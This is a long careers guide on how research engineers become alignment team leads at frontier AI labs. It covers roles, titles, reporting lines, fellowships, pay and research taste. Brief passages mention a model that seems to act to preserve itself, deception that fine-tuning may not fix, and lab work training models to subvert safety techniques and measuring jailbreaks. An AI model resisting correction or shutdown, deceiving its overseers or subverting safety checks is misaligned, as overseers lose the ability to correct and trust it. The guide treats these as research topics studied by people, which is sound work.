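# How research engineers become alignment team leads at frontier AI labs

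## What an alignment team lead does at a frontier lab

AI alignment is the part of machine-learning research aimed at making AI models pursue the goals people intend. Frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which train the most capable general models, have teams for this research. Anthropic's *Alignment* page divides its team's work into "alignment training" and "evaluation and oversight". People in the training branch develop methods, environments and datasets meant to make the company's Claude model helpful, honest and harmless, and also work on the persona Claude presents to users. People in the oversight branch test how models behave in a wide range of circumstances and build safety structures around those models.

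"Safety team" is a wider term than "alignment team". Safety staff also deal with customer misuse, test models for dangerous capabilities and maintain product safeguards. At OpenAI the two are hard to separate. Johannes Heidecke ran the company's safety systems from 2024 to July 2026, and his remit ranged from model alignment to evaluations of dangerous capabilities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026). Much of what outsiders know about alignment careers comes from safety teams in this wider sense.

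A newcomer to an alignment team is usually a research engineer, who mainly builds and runs experiments and the software for them, or a research scientist, who mainly chooses questions and designs studies. Most begin as individual contributors, meaning they manage nobody. The distinction between engineer and scientist is slight, and some teams have dropped it, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities). *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) describes a single role of "member of technical staff", which some people fill more as engineers and others more as scientists.

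Above the individual contributors come the leads, and here the vocabulary gets slippery, because people use "lead" for three different jobs.

A research lead sets a team's technical direction by deciding which problems to take on, which experiments deserve people and computing time, and when to drop an approach. Research leads may manage nobody. A people manager is responsible for the team's hiring, performance reviews and career development. The head of several teams manages other leads and spends a good part of the week dealing with the rest of the company.

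Neel Nanda runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models. In a mid-2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, he said that a few senior people deal with the wider company on behalf of safety. Most researchers below them, he said, influence the company by giving those people evidence that a technique works, or code that a product team can easily accept. He named Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan as safety leaders he wanted to see empowered in this way. He also said that becoming an adviser whom decision makers trust takes a lot of time away from research, which engineers who want the top job may want to know early.

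### The research lead and the people manager

Anthropic's job advertisements explicitly split the first two jobs between two people. In *Research Manager, Interpretability*, a listing that invites expressions of interest, the manager works alongside an "individual contributor research lead". In *Team Manager, Alignment Finetuning*, the manager works with a "Technical Research Lead" on a team that develops training techniques to improve models' values, honesty and character. OpenAI's *Technical Lead, Safety Research* describes a role similar to that of these research leads. The person sets direction and does research, with no stated duty to hire, appraise or coach anybody.

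The three listings are still the best public definitions of these jobs, but none reliably indicates a current vacancy. The OpenAI copy predates the company's July 2026 reorganization, the finetuning listing is older, and Anthropic says in the interpretability listing that it has no manager position open on that team.

| | Anthropic: interpretability manager | Anthropic: finetuning manager | OpenAI: technical lead |
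|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Work with the research lead on direction, project planning and execution | Develop and carry out the roadmap with the research lead | Set research directions, goals and milestones; develop hard evaluations to track progress |
| Research | No research of one's own; keep a deep understanding of the team's technical work | No research of one's own; improve how the team evaluates its alignment methods | Lead or personally do exploratory research; put new methods into core model training |
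| People | Coach members; manage careers and performance | Support the growth of researchers and engineers | No stated duty |
| Hiring | Plan hiring, find candidates and close offers | Drive recruiting while keeping standards high | No stated duty |
| Other teams | Find collaborations; report results to leadership | Coordinate with other alignment, finetuning and misuse teams | Coordinate with research, policy, misuse and alignment teams |
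| Experience | At least 2–5 years as a manager of technical teams | 5+ years of technical work, 2+ years managing | 4+ years in AI safety; past leadership of large research efforts |
| Advertised annual pay | $340,000–$425,000 (base) | $315,000–$560,000 | $460,000–$555,000 |

The manager and lead roles overlap more than their titles suggest. Anthropic's interpretability manager and research lead share responsibility for direction, hiring and people development, but the manager is not primarily responsible for the ideas. Anthropic describes the manager's job as turning research ideas into "tangible goals" and overseeing their execution, and it points applicants who mainly want to make technical contributions toward its engineer and scientist roles. OpenAI's technical lead is responsible for the ideas, but the listing gives them no say in anyone's appraisal. Presumably someone else at OpenAI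 handles appraisals, but the company does not say who.

The experience row matters most for a research engineer. Both Anthropic listings call for at least two years of managing technical teams, which someone who has never had a direct report cannot show. OpenAI wants a record of practical safety research and of leading large research efforts, which an individual contributor can build project by project. It also wants a PhD or another degree in computer science, machine learning or a related field. Labs may well be more flexible with people they already employ, and the listings are not evidence about internal promotion. But if the criteria for outsiders are any guide, an engineer can more easily reach the research lead's job, while the manager's job requires earlier management experience elsewhere, perhaps with a smaller group. The pay bands give no reason to think the research lead is junior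 to the manager, though the comparison is weak because the listings come from two companies and their dates are unknown.

Some leads both set research direction and manage people. Nanda does both, and he told 80,000 Hours that he finds managing and supervising people "really fun", whereas many researchers do it grudgingly. "Lead" can also be a courtesy title that carries none of these duties, so a person considering an offer should ask who decides what the team works on next quarter, who writes the appraisals, and who can open a new position.

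### Why titles are a poor guide to rank

The title "member of technical staff" shows that someone does technical work but not how senior they are, so it can describe a new engineer or a founder. Mint's *IPO*, an October 2026 report on Anthropic's stock-market filing, gives that title for Chris Olah, who co-founded the company and owns about 242.9 million of its shares, more than the chief executive does. According to Anthropic's interpretability listing, he is also the interpretability team's research lead.

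Conventional titles are not much better at showing who leads a team. *Neel Nanda*, a profile by MATS, a program that pairs newcomers to alignment with experienced mentors, has "Senior Research Scientist" under his name and mentions only in the text below that he leads a team. Another senior research scientist might lead nobody. An engineer can also take over a team and keep the same title, so a public résumé may show no promotion, which makes careers harder to measure from the outside.

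Press reports tend to err in the other direction, overstating a person's role. When David Robinson left OpenAI in October 2026, Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* called him the "Safety Systems team leader" and said he was promoted to that post in 2024. But The Next Web reports that Heidecke took over as head of safety systems in 2024, and Mint itself lists Heidecke under that title among the year's departures. In a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson says he led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with each major launch. That is important work, but it is a narrower job than running all of Safety Systems, and most likely he led one team within it.

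Papers can help an outsider work out who leads a team's research. In machine learning, the person who did most of the work usually comes first in the author list, and the senior person often comes last. Nanda relies on this convention when he advises job-seekers to email first authors, who are more likely to have time than the "fancy academic" at the end. Someone who is regularly the last author on one team's papers is probably its research lead, though the author list doesn't show who manages the team's members. If a paper includes a note on contributions, it may also record who proposed the project and who supervised it.

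Teams' own posts are more direct. Farquhar and Shah state that Shah leads the DeepMind team. Job advertisements sometimes name the lead, as Anthropic's does with Olah, and researchers occasionally mention their managers in interviews. I would trust any of these sources more than a headline, and more still where two of them agree.

### Who reports to whom in December 2026

**OpenAI** has the best-documented reporting line. In a leaked July 2026 memo, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title is vice president of research and safety, according to The Next Web and other outlets citing Wired. Safety and research merged under her as part of the change. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems when Heidecke left. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026) adds that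 OpenAI also has a separate Head of Preparedness, hired earlier in the year to work on severe risks.

The lead of a research team within Safety Systems therefore probably reports to Jain, directly or through a layer in between, and Jain to Glaese. Glaese's superior does not appear in the coverage, though Chen is the obvious candidate. Robinson's exit is the only relevant change known since the start of October. As of December, there seems to be no public announcement of a permanent successor to Heidecke, so the position directly above the team leads has been filled on an interim basis for about five months.

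**Google DeepMind**'s reporting structure is clear in the middle but unclear at the top. In a mid-2025 interview, Nanda called Shah his manager. He also said that Arthur Conmy ran a team applying interpretability to deployed models, and that Vikrant Varma ran a small engineering team that sped up everyone else's research. Shah still led the AGI Safety and Alignment Team in July 2026. There are therefore at least three levels: researchers, team leads, and Shah.

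There is little evidence about the reporting line above Shah. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report of September 17 that relays the Financial Times, identifies DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg as chief AGI scientist. It describes Shah and Dragan, who had just co-written an essay criticizing the speed of an OpenAI release, only as DeepMind researchers. All three were evidently still there in the autumn, but the article doesn't show who manages whom among them.

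At **Anthropic**, by contrast, outsiders know several of the leads by name but almost nothing about how their roles relate. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, identifies Evan Hubinger as the company's alignment science lead as of September. Amanda Askell leads the team that shapes Claude's character, according to W Magazine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, and Olah is the research lead for interpretability. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, is chief science officer. Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (November 19, 2026) lists his responsibilities as technical research, model evaluation and reducing risks from advanced AI.

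It would make sense for the alignment leads to report to Kaplan, but this is a guess that no public source seems to confirm.

The top of the company is better documented, because Anthropic had to describe it to investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, lists Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as president and chair of the board. A majority of the board will be directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove. These arrangements are above the level of a team lead and don't show who approves a research plan.

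### How large the teams are

Few team sizes are public, and most of those come from conversation. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours in mid-2025, said Nanda's team had "I think eight people", and Nanda didn't correct him. Nanda guessed that Anthropic's interpretability team had "25+ people or something", up from about four when he joined it. A lead might therefore be responsible for a group small enough to talk to every day, or for one large enough to need a separate manager, which may be part of why Anthropic advertises for a manager.

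Both numbers are old by the standards of this industry. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* cites the same filing for Anthropic's headcount, which rose more than fivefold, from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by September 30, 2026. These figures cover the whole company, so they don't show how much the alignment teams grew, but with growth this fast, a figure from 2025 is a bad guide to the teams' size now.

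No frontier lab appears to publish how many of its safety engineers become leads, how many apply for such posts, or how long the successful ones wait. This section covers people who got the job, because those who wanted it and did not get it are mostly invisible from outside. Without a count of them, nobody can use a list of careers to estimate the odds of becoming a lead.

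## Which entry role to take

An engineer offered permanent research work on an alignment team should usually take it, whatever the job title. Few people get such an offer. The rest have to decide whether to keep applying for permanent jobs or try a short placement first. Placements are hard to get too, and MATS made offers to fewer than 6% of its applicants for summer 2026.

The usual ways in are a permanent job as a research engineer or research scientist, a residency or fellowship at a lab, and an outside mentoring program such as MATS.

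### Permanent jobs

Anthropic advertises the engineer and scientist roles as one job. Its San Francisco listing, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, requires significant engineering experience, some experience contributing to empirical AI research, and some familiarity with AI safety. Published papers are only a plus, and equivalent experience can replace a bachelor's degree. The job pays $350,000 to $500,000. The same work in London pays £250,000 to £270,000, but Anthropic is giving San Francisco priority and warns that London applicants may hear nothing back unless they are an unusually strong fit.

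The projects Anthropic lists mix building and research. New hires might train a model to subvert the company's safety techniques, or write tools that measure how well new jailbreaks work. They also contribute ideas and writing to papers. Anthropic doesn't promise anyone a project of their own, and it says it concentrates on a few large research efforts, so a newcomer will mostly propose ideas within somebody else's plan.

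Google still recruits under separate titles. For the London job, Google's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, some work with research teams, and three years in software development, machine learning engineering or machine learning research. Google advertised the job in the United States at $174,000 to $253,000 plus equity, about half of Anthropic's range.

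Nanda told 80,000 Hours that labs care most about research ability, preferably with proof, and engineering skill. By engineering he means navigating a codebase that hundreds of people are changing at once, not solving coding puzzles. That skill is hard to learn outside a large tech company, though a brilliant researcher can get by without it. In practice, then, people applying as scientists rely on their research record, and people applying as engineers rely on the systems they have built.

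80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* also describes two rough tests an engineer can try at home. Google DeepMind's safety team once said it would probably interview anyone who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted people who could, in a few weeks, add a complex feature to a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. Coding agents can now do a good part of that work, so the labs have probably changed their standards since.

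Recent demand seems to favor engineers. According to Wiblin's summary of a 2026 interview, Shah saw more demand for software engineering relative to machine learning research, though research taste (a feel for which problems and experiments are worth the time) still mattered. He also said Google DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Residencies, fellowships and MATS

OpenAI designed its residency for people from outside AI. The program's manager, Jackie Hehir, told prospective applicants that residents don't come from machine learning PhD programs or rival labs and need no degree, but that their math and programming must be as good as a full-time hire's (Lazarus, 2025, *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up*). OpenAI welcomes self-taught engineers and says it is looking for "future leaders in AI research and development".

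OpenAI residents are employees from the first day. According to OpenAI, they work on their team's active projects, so they have good colleagues but little say over which question they research. The residency covers research across OpenAI, so someone who wants to work on alignment should find out which team has a place for them before accepting.

The Anthropic Fellows Program is only for safety research, and it gives people more choice of project. Mentors pitch ideas, and fellows pick one and shape it with the mentor, aiming for a public result such as a paper. Anthropic says it cares more about the ability to carry out research than about credentials, and it requires no PhD, papers or machine learning experience. Anthropic planned the pilot for 10 to 15 fellows over six months, but the program has changed a lot since then and now lasts four months.

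MATS runs for 12 weeks, mainly in Berkeley and London, with mentors from the labs and from nonprofits. Its selection process is the best documented of the three. Applicants first submit written answers and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those applying for empirical research then take assessments of research taste and technical skill, including three to five hours of coding, before mentors review and rank them.

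*How many applicants made it to each stage?*, MATS's unsigned analysis of its own data, includes the scoring formula for the summer 2026 empirical track. Research skills count for 50% of the score, technical execution for 35% and soft skills for 15%. Software engineering makes up 30% of technical execution, so it is worth 10.5% of the total. MATS also multiplied the research score by 0.6 for applicants whose experience was far from the projects they wanted to join. An excellent software engineer with no research record is therefore at a large disadvantage.

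Across three cohorts, MATS (2026) found that scores on CodeSignal, a standardized coding test, predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. Mentors rated only people who had already been through selection, which weakens any correlation, so this isn't evidence that coding is useless. An applicant's publication record was the most consistent signal, but everything in the application together explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. Because applications predict ratings so imperfectly, rejected applicants have good reason to try again, and MATS doesn't hold earlier attempts against them.

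Supervision at MATS can be light. Nanda puts his fellows into pairs and meets each pair for an hour and a half a week, and he told 80,000 Hours that he often doesn't read their code. He provides judgment about priorities, which takes little of his time and which a beginner would struggle to replace. Fellows and mentors develop the research direction together, and fellows get more independence as the program goes on. Those who do well can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS's *Summer 2026* puts the recent acceptance rate at roughly 80%.

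| Way in | What selection tests | Length | Pay | Supervision | Own project from the start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research engineer | Engineering experience; some exposure to research | Permanent | $350,000–$500,000 a year at Anthropic; $174,000–$253,000 plus equity at Google | Manager, research lead or both | Can suggest ideas; no promise of a project |
| Research scientist | Research record, then engineering | Permanent | Same range as engineers at Anthropic | Manager, research lead or both | More likely, but depends on the team |
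| OpenAI Residency | Math and programming at the level of full-time staff | 6 months | $18,300 a month plus equity | Senior researchers and engineers | No; joins a team's active project |
| Anthropic Fellows | Ability to carry out research | 4 months | Stipend, plus about $15,000 a month for computing | Anthropic mentors | Partly; chooses from mentors' ideas |
| MATS | Reasoning, coding, research taste, mentor review | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and computing | Mentor and research manager | Partly; develops one with a mentor |

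The residency's monthly rate comes from OpenAI's *Residency 2026* (2025), and the MATS stipend from MATS' call for its winter 2027 cohort.

### What the outcome figures count

All three programs publish encouraging numbers about themselves. None of them has had an outsider check the count, and they are counting different things.

| | OpenAI Residency | Anthropic Fellows | MATS |
|---|---|---|---|
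| Who counted | Program manager, reported by Lazarus | Anthropic | MATS |
| Period | Up to July 2025 | Since early 2025; no end date given | Applications for summer 2026; careers of pre-2026 alumni |
| Applicants | No public figure | No public figure | 2,203 |
| Places | About 30 a year | More than 200 in total | 126 offers of a place |
| Papers | No public figure | Over 65% of fellows published | More than 215 publications in four years |
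| Job offers | Nearly every resident who performs well | No public figure | No public figure |
| Permanent hires | Everyone with an offer had accepted | Over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic | No count of hires by labs; 75% of alumni work in the field |

OpenAI's figure sounds the best but is the least informative. According to Lazarus, "nearly every resident who performs well" gets an offer, but Hehir didn't say how many residents perform well. The statement could be true even if only half of them did. The 100% acceptance rate shows that people want the job, but not how many residents are offered one.

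Anthropic's 35% figure is the most useful for an applicant, because it counts people who took full-time jobs at the company, out of everyone in past cohorts, including the fellows who did badly. With 200 fellows, 35% would be 70 people. The number hired may be lower, since fellows still in the program shouldn't be counted in the 200. The share who got an offer is presumably higher than 35%, because some fellows will have turned Anthropic down or gone back to a degree. These jobs are in AI safety broadly, and fellows work on security and model welfare as well as alignment.

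MATS's 75% figure counts alumni working in "AI alignment, transparency, and security" for any employer, and it treats a startup founder the same as an engineer at Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, MATS put the share at about 80%, but it described the field differently then, so the lower figure doesn't show that placement got worse.

One MATS dataset has a column for frontier labs, but it can't be used to estimate anyone's chance of joining one. The data come from a survey of MATS alumni in the third quarter of 2025, which got 123 responses. In the latest cohort, 100% of respondents fall under "frontier lab" and 94% under "AI safety org". Both figures can't be true in the ordinary sense of those terms, and the analysis doesn't define them. MATS also warns that the survey attracted its more successful alumni.

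A better reason to take placements seriously is that a fellowship lets candidates work with people who may later hire or recommend them. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across AI safety. They trusted direct experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague whose judgment they knew, more than credentials, interviews or even publications.

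Some of the same people also said that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision. That matters to anyone hoping to lead, because they can be hired after a placement without having shown that they can choose a direction. The report summarizes impressions and comes from an organization that runs fellowships. The organization has an interest in the first finding but not the second, so the second is easier to believe.

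### Whether the engineer title holds people back

The choice between entering as a research engineer and entering as a research scientist seems unlikely to matter at Anthropic. The company advertises the two roles together, with one set of criteria and one salary range, and looks for people who would call themselves both scientist and engineer.

It is less clear whether Google DeepMind still separates the two roles. In 2025 its alignment team hired research scientists and research engineers separately, and directed strong software engineers with some machine learning background to the engineer role. It planned to hire more engineers at first and a more even mix later in the year. By July 2026 the team was describing a single technical role, as noted in the previous section. Yet Google posted an advertisement for a "Research Engineer" in London on July 23 and another in the United States on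 August 14. An August copy of the Effective Altruism job board also lists a "Research Scientist, Safety Oversight" at Google DeepMind.

Google's job titles still distinguish engineers from scientists, though the people running the team play the distinction down. Team leads who don't care about titles may still have to work within a company where they matter. It is unknown whether the distinction affects promotions, because no public evidence compares how often Google's engineers and scientists go on to lead teams.

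The work an engineer does limits them more than their title. According to the MATS interviews, frontier labs separate safety research from implementation, which means getting a safety technique into a production model without making the model worse at everything else. Implementation takes senior software skills, and labs mostly fill those jobs with existing engineers. An engineer who spends three years on implementation will be valuable to the company but may have no research to show for it. Nanda gave 80,000 Hours a similar warning about teams that "might want you to just be an engineer", or that allow research only on one narrow agenda.

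The forecasts in those interviews support the same conclusion. Interviewees expected demand for junior people who carry out other people's experiments to fall within two to five years as AI takes over more of the work. They expected research taste and the judgment to catch bad AI-written code to become more valuable. Shah's view that engineers are in demand is compatible with this if he means senior engineers.

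### The argument over the PhD

The case for a PhD rests on the difference between research leads and contributors. 80,000 Hours defines a lead as someone who proposes projects, manages a team and sets direction, and a contributor as someone who mainly carries out the research. Anthropic, by contrast, gives people management to someone other than the lead. 80,000 Hours says that strong software engineers can apply for contributor jobs right away, and that people who could get into a top-10 machine learning PhD are "on track to become a research lead".

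The article also says that the vast majority of research leads have PhDs. Shah, who knows the field well, reviewed the article, but no count supports the claim.

Even if it is right, it may overstate how much a PhD helps. 80,000 Hours itself estimates that getting into a top-20 program takes something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference. Anyone with those papers is a promising researcher before starting the PhD. Many of today's leads also trained when there were few alternatives to a PhD. MATS dates from late 2021, the OpenAI Residency from 2022 and the Anthropic Fellows Program from 2025, so their alumni have had little time to become leads.

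Nanda has only an undergraduate degree, and he jokes that the most important thing he did was avoid spending five years on a PhD. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he called a paper "a portable credential", which counts whether its author wrote it at a famous university or alone. He added that busy people use shortcuts, so they are more likely to read a paper from a prestigious lab.

These views conflict less than they seem to. Nanda's point about papers concerns getting hired, while 80,000 Hours sees the main benefit of a PhD as practice at setting and pursuing one's own agenda. Nanda agrees that universities are often better for that, because students can work on odd ideas that a manager in industry might block. 80,000 Hours accepts that contributors can become leads without a PhD and that some large labs have blurred the boundary. They may still disagree about whether a lab job gives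 an engineer enough practice at choosing problems, which the next section discusses.

For someone who can already get an engineering job at a lab, four to six years is a long time to spend on that practice. A PhD begun in 2027 would end between 2031 and 2033, and hiring in this field could be completely different by then. 80,000 Hours replies that personal fit matters more than delay and that students can drop out if things change. That is a fair point for someone with an excellent supervisor and a relevant topic. Nanda goes further and thinks students should leave as soon as a better research job turns up. He persuaded Josh Engels, who was doing a PhD in interpretability, to leave a few years early and join his team.

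### A permanent job or a six-month fellowship

Suppose a strong software engineer with no published papers is offered both a permanent engineering job at a frontier lab and a six-month fellowship with the same terms as the OpenAI Residency.

Whether the residency pays more than a permanent job depends on which lab made the permanent offer. The residency pays $109,800 for six months. Six months at the bottom of Anthropic's range pays $175,000, so taking the residency instead means giving up at least $65,200 in salary. Six months at the bottom of Google's range pays $87,000, which is $22,800 less than the residency. Both comparisons leave out equity and bonuses, which could easily be larger than the difference in salary.

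If the permanent job is on an alignment research team, the engineer should take it, because the fellowship would mostly be a way to compete for that kind of job. The job also offers the same kind of colleagues as the fellowship and a chance to contribute to papers, and it doesn't end after six months.

A fellowship is the better choice if the permanent job is implementation or general infrastructure with no realistic route onto a paper, because it offers a research record and a mentor who can vouch for the engineer. For someone who wants to set a research direction, four months as an Anthropic fellow would do more than the OpenAI Residency. Fellows have a choice of project and about a two-in-three chance of publishing, while residents join existing projects and may not work on safety at all. The Anthropic fellowship is also riskier, since fewer than half of fellows in past cohorts ended up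 at Anthropic, and an engineer who has turned down a permanent job needs savings to cover the job search that might follow.

Vikrant Varma's team builds tools for Google DeepMind's safety researchers. Nanda passed on a message from Varma that good engineers could be very useful there without a research background, especially if they already work at Google. For a Google engineer, emailing that team is an easier first step than resigning for a fellowship.

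It can be hard to tell which sort of job an offer is for, since "research engineer" covers both. Nanda recommends talking candidly to people who work under the prospective manager. The engineer could ask them what the last few engineers hired onto the team did in their first year, whether their names are on its papers, and whether any of them has run a project. If nobody can name an engineer who has run one, it would be reasonable to ask the lab for a later start date and do the fellowship first.

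## From running experiments to setting a research direction

An engineer who joins an alignment team usually starts by running experiments someone else designed. Those who become leads gradually take over more decisions, until they decide what other people work on. No frontier lab appears to publish these steps. The ones below come from Nanda's mid-2025 interview with 80,000 Hours and OpenAI's technical lead listing, with some inference about how people fail. In practice, people skip steps or take them out of order.

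| Step | New decision | What a manager can see | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run someone else's experiment | How to build it, and whether to believe the result | Speed, working code, errors the engineer caught first | Reporting a number without asking what else could explain it |
| Own a project | When to dig deeper, change approach or stop | Whether plans change as results come in; a clear write-up | Getting attached to an early hypothesis |
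| Propose a project | Which question deserves months of work | A written case and a cheap first test; much later, the outcome | Picking a question because it is easy or fun to run |
| Supervise a fellow or new hire | What to decide for them and what to leave alone | Their progress, and whether they need less help over time | Doing their work for them |
| Coordinate several projects | Where people and computing time go | Whether the projects add up to something; which ones ended | Starting projects and never closing any |

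Nanda gives the example of a model that seems to act to preserve itself. Suppose a research lead suspects that the model is merely confused by its instructions, and asks an engineer to reword the prompt and rerun the test. If the behavior disappears, the engineer has to judge whether the new wording cleared up the confusion or just hinted at the answer the testers wanted. An engineer who raises that doubt and proposes an experiment to settle it is already doing part of the project owner's job.

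Owning a project means deciding what to do while the answer is still unclear. Nanda divides research into exploring a problem, testing hypotheses about it, and writing up the result. In interpretability, exploring often takes more than half the project, yet many people don't realize it is a stage. They feel they are failing because they have no hypothesis, or they spend weeks on the first odd pattern they find. He suggests asking every day or two whether you have learned anything, and switching tools if you haven't. Exploration is awkward for managers too, since a good week may produce no result to show, but they can at least check whether the engineer can explain what the week ruled out.

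Proposing a project is a bigger jump. The engineer in the example might want to find out whether confusion also explains other alarming test results. A manager can check whether the proposal includes an experiment that could rule out the idea in the first week, but neither of them will know for months whether the question was a good one.

Supervising can start earlier than many engineers expect. Nanda advises people who want a mentor to write to someone who joined a team in the past six months, because that person has more free time and still knows plenty that a newcomer doesn't. So an engineer in their first year could reasonably offer to help supervise a fellow. Doing so would show them whether they enjoy it and begin to fill the gap in management experience described earlier, though a lab may not count informal mentoring. A strong engineer may be tempted to fix the fellow's code personally,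 but then the project can go well without the manager learning anything about how the engineer supervises.

Someone who coordinates several projects also has to end some of them, which even experienced people find hard. Neel Nanda takes on eight fellows every six months or so, but he told 80,000 Hours that he isn't very good at getting people to move on, and he had about 16 at the time. OpenAI expects its technical lead to make technical approaches work together across safety research and related teams. Individual contributors get little practice at that because most of them see one project at a time.

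### Research taste

Research taste is the feel for what is worth a researcher's time. Nanda applies the term to choosing a project, which people often think is all it means, and also to smaller decisions, such as which direction within a project looks most promising or how to design an experiment that is easy to run and still tests what the researcher cares about.

Taste takes longer to learn than coding because the feedback is so slow. Nanda's estimates to 80,000 Hours were roughly these:

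| Skill | Time until you find out how you did |
|---|---|
| Writing code | Minutes to hours |
| Understanding a concept | Hours |
| Designing an experiment | Days to weeks |
| Choosing a direction within a project | Weeks, maybe months |
| Choosing the project | Months |

A programmer can run code and see what happens, but nobody can tell whether a research project was worth doing until it has gone through exploration, experiments and a write-up. Even then the answer is unclear, because a good idea can fail when there's a bug in the code, and sometimes a poor idea gets good results by chance.

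Nanda compares learning research taste to training a neural network, which needs plenty of good data. A researcher who finishes a project every four months learns three times a year whether they chose a good one. Nanda takes on eight new fellows every six months, who work in pairs, so he sees about eight projects a year in addition to his own team's. Seeing more projects is a good reason to start supervising early, even for someone who doesn't want to become a people manager.

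A mentor can also shorten the wait. An engineer who writes down which of three experiments they would run, and only then asks the mentor, gets an answer the same afternoon. They will pick up some of the mentor's mistakes this way, so it's worth checking months later who was right. Nanda advises beginners to start with the skills that are quicker to learn and not to worry about taste at first. Those without a mentor can try unambitious projects, such as small improvements to existing papers, and drop them if they don't work.

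*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested the research taste of 25 human experts by having them predict which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. In natural language processing they were right 48.9% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with a tool for finding papers got 64.4%.

Taste may still be real despite this result. The ideas came from conference papers, so somebody had already thought them worth testing, and the experts weren't tested on spotting hopeless ones or judging whether a question mattered. But the result should make managers wary of choosing between two decent proposals by how confidently people argue for them. If a small trial is possible, running it is probably better.

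### Three kinds of team an engineer can lead

At Google DeepMind in mid-2025, Nanda led a team that chose research questions, Vikrant Varma led one that helped other researchers work faster, and Arthur Conmy led one that got safety methods into products.

On a team like Nanda's, the lead mostly contributes research taste. 80,000 Hours describes research lead roles in its career guide as less focused on programming than contributor roles, and says they need more taste and theoretical understanding. An engineer who was the team's best programmer therefore loses some of that advantage by becoming its lead.

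Varma's kind of team suits engineers better. Nanda said that even at a mature technology company, a small research team has unusual needs, and engineers can find many ways to speed up its experiments. He was one of the people the team served, and he called it "super impactful". The lead has to work out which delays hold research back. Feedback comes quickly, because the users sit nearby and it is easy to check whether an experiment that took a day now takes an hour. The risk is building an elegant system for a project that the researchers abandon a month later. The lead has real responsibility for how fast the research goes, but only indirectly influences what it is about.

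A team like Conmy's has to convince people who don't work on safety. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the people who decide what goes into a frontier model care about four things.

To be effective, the method has to solve a problem that the product's owners believe they have. The usual fix for a safety issue is to fine-tune the model on more examples of the right behavior. Nanda said this often works, but he expects it to fail for problems like deception. A lead who proposes something more elaborate has to show why the usual fix isn't enough.

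Nanda thinks academics often overlook side effects. As an invented example, suppose a monitor for cybercrime wrongly flags one harmless prompt in a thousand, which could look fine in a paper. On a product with 100 million prompts a day, it would block about 100,000 harmless requests. If 1,000 of that day's prompts were real attempts at cybercrime and the monitor caught 900, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. This is why a product team first asks how the monitor handles ordinary traffic.

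Extra fine-tuning data adds almost nothing to the cost of running a model, but having a second large model check every query is very expensive.

**Difficulty of implementation.** Researchers made Golden Gate Claude by altering a version of Claude's internal workings so that it became obsessed with the bridge. Nanda imagined a "Golden Rule Gemini", with the concept of being ethical turned up instead. This would take very little extra computation, but engineers would have to change the highly optimized code that serves the model. Other teams use that code too, and each would have to check whether the change breaks anything for them. A new model architecture would be even harder to introduce, because the people who train the model would also have to agree. A separate classifier that only reads the model's output is fairly easy to add.

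The lead of a product team may therefore be right to choose a weaker method that fewer people have to approve. Nanda also recommends finding a use for the technique that colleagues want now, even if it has little to do with safety. Once the technique is running, the team can ask for a small addition to something the company already does, which is much easier than asking for a new component.

A tools or product team is probably the more natural first team for most research engineers to lead, because they can judge the work from experience and don't have to wait months to learn whether they chose well. Someone who eventually wants to set research questions should keep at least one research project going while leading such a team.

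### Does good individual work predict good leading?

The best evidence comes from sales. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) studied 38,843 sales workers at 131 US-based firms from 2005 to 2011. The firms promoted 1,553 of them to manager. The paper defines the Peter Principle as firms promoting people who excel in their current job at the expense of those who would make the best managers.

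The study measured managers' performance by their subordinates' sales. Many workers changed managers, so the study could compare the same worker's sales under different bosses and avoid crediting a manager for inheriting a strong team. It also removed the effects of anything that affected a whole firm in a given month, such as a jump in demand.

Doubling a worker's sales relative to colleagues raised their chance of promotion in a given month by 32%, from a base of 0.23%. Yet among workers who were promoted, doubled sales before promotion were associated with a 6.1% drop in each subordinate's sales afterward.

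The 6.1% figure is uncertain because it is statistically significant only at the 10% level, although the pattern was slightly stronger among managers who took over people they hadn't worked with before. Past sales alone explained less than 2% of the variation in the managers' measured quality. The safer conclusion is that high sales barely predicted how well a salesperson would manage, and certainly weren't a reason to expect a better manager.

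Firms might promote a mediocre seller only if they see something else in that person, which would produce the same pattern. Benson and colleagues checked this by looking at borderline cases, people who got promoted because their firm happened to be promoting many workers that month. The better sellers among them still made worse managers. The economists estimated that firms choosing purely for managerial ability would have had managers about 30% better, measured by the effect on subordinates' sales. That doesn't prove the firms were wrong, because the prospect of promotion may make everyone else sell harder.

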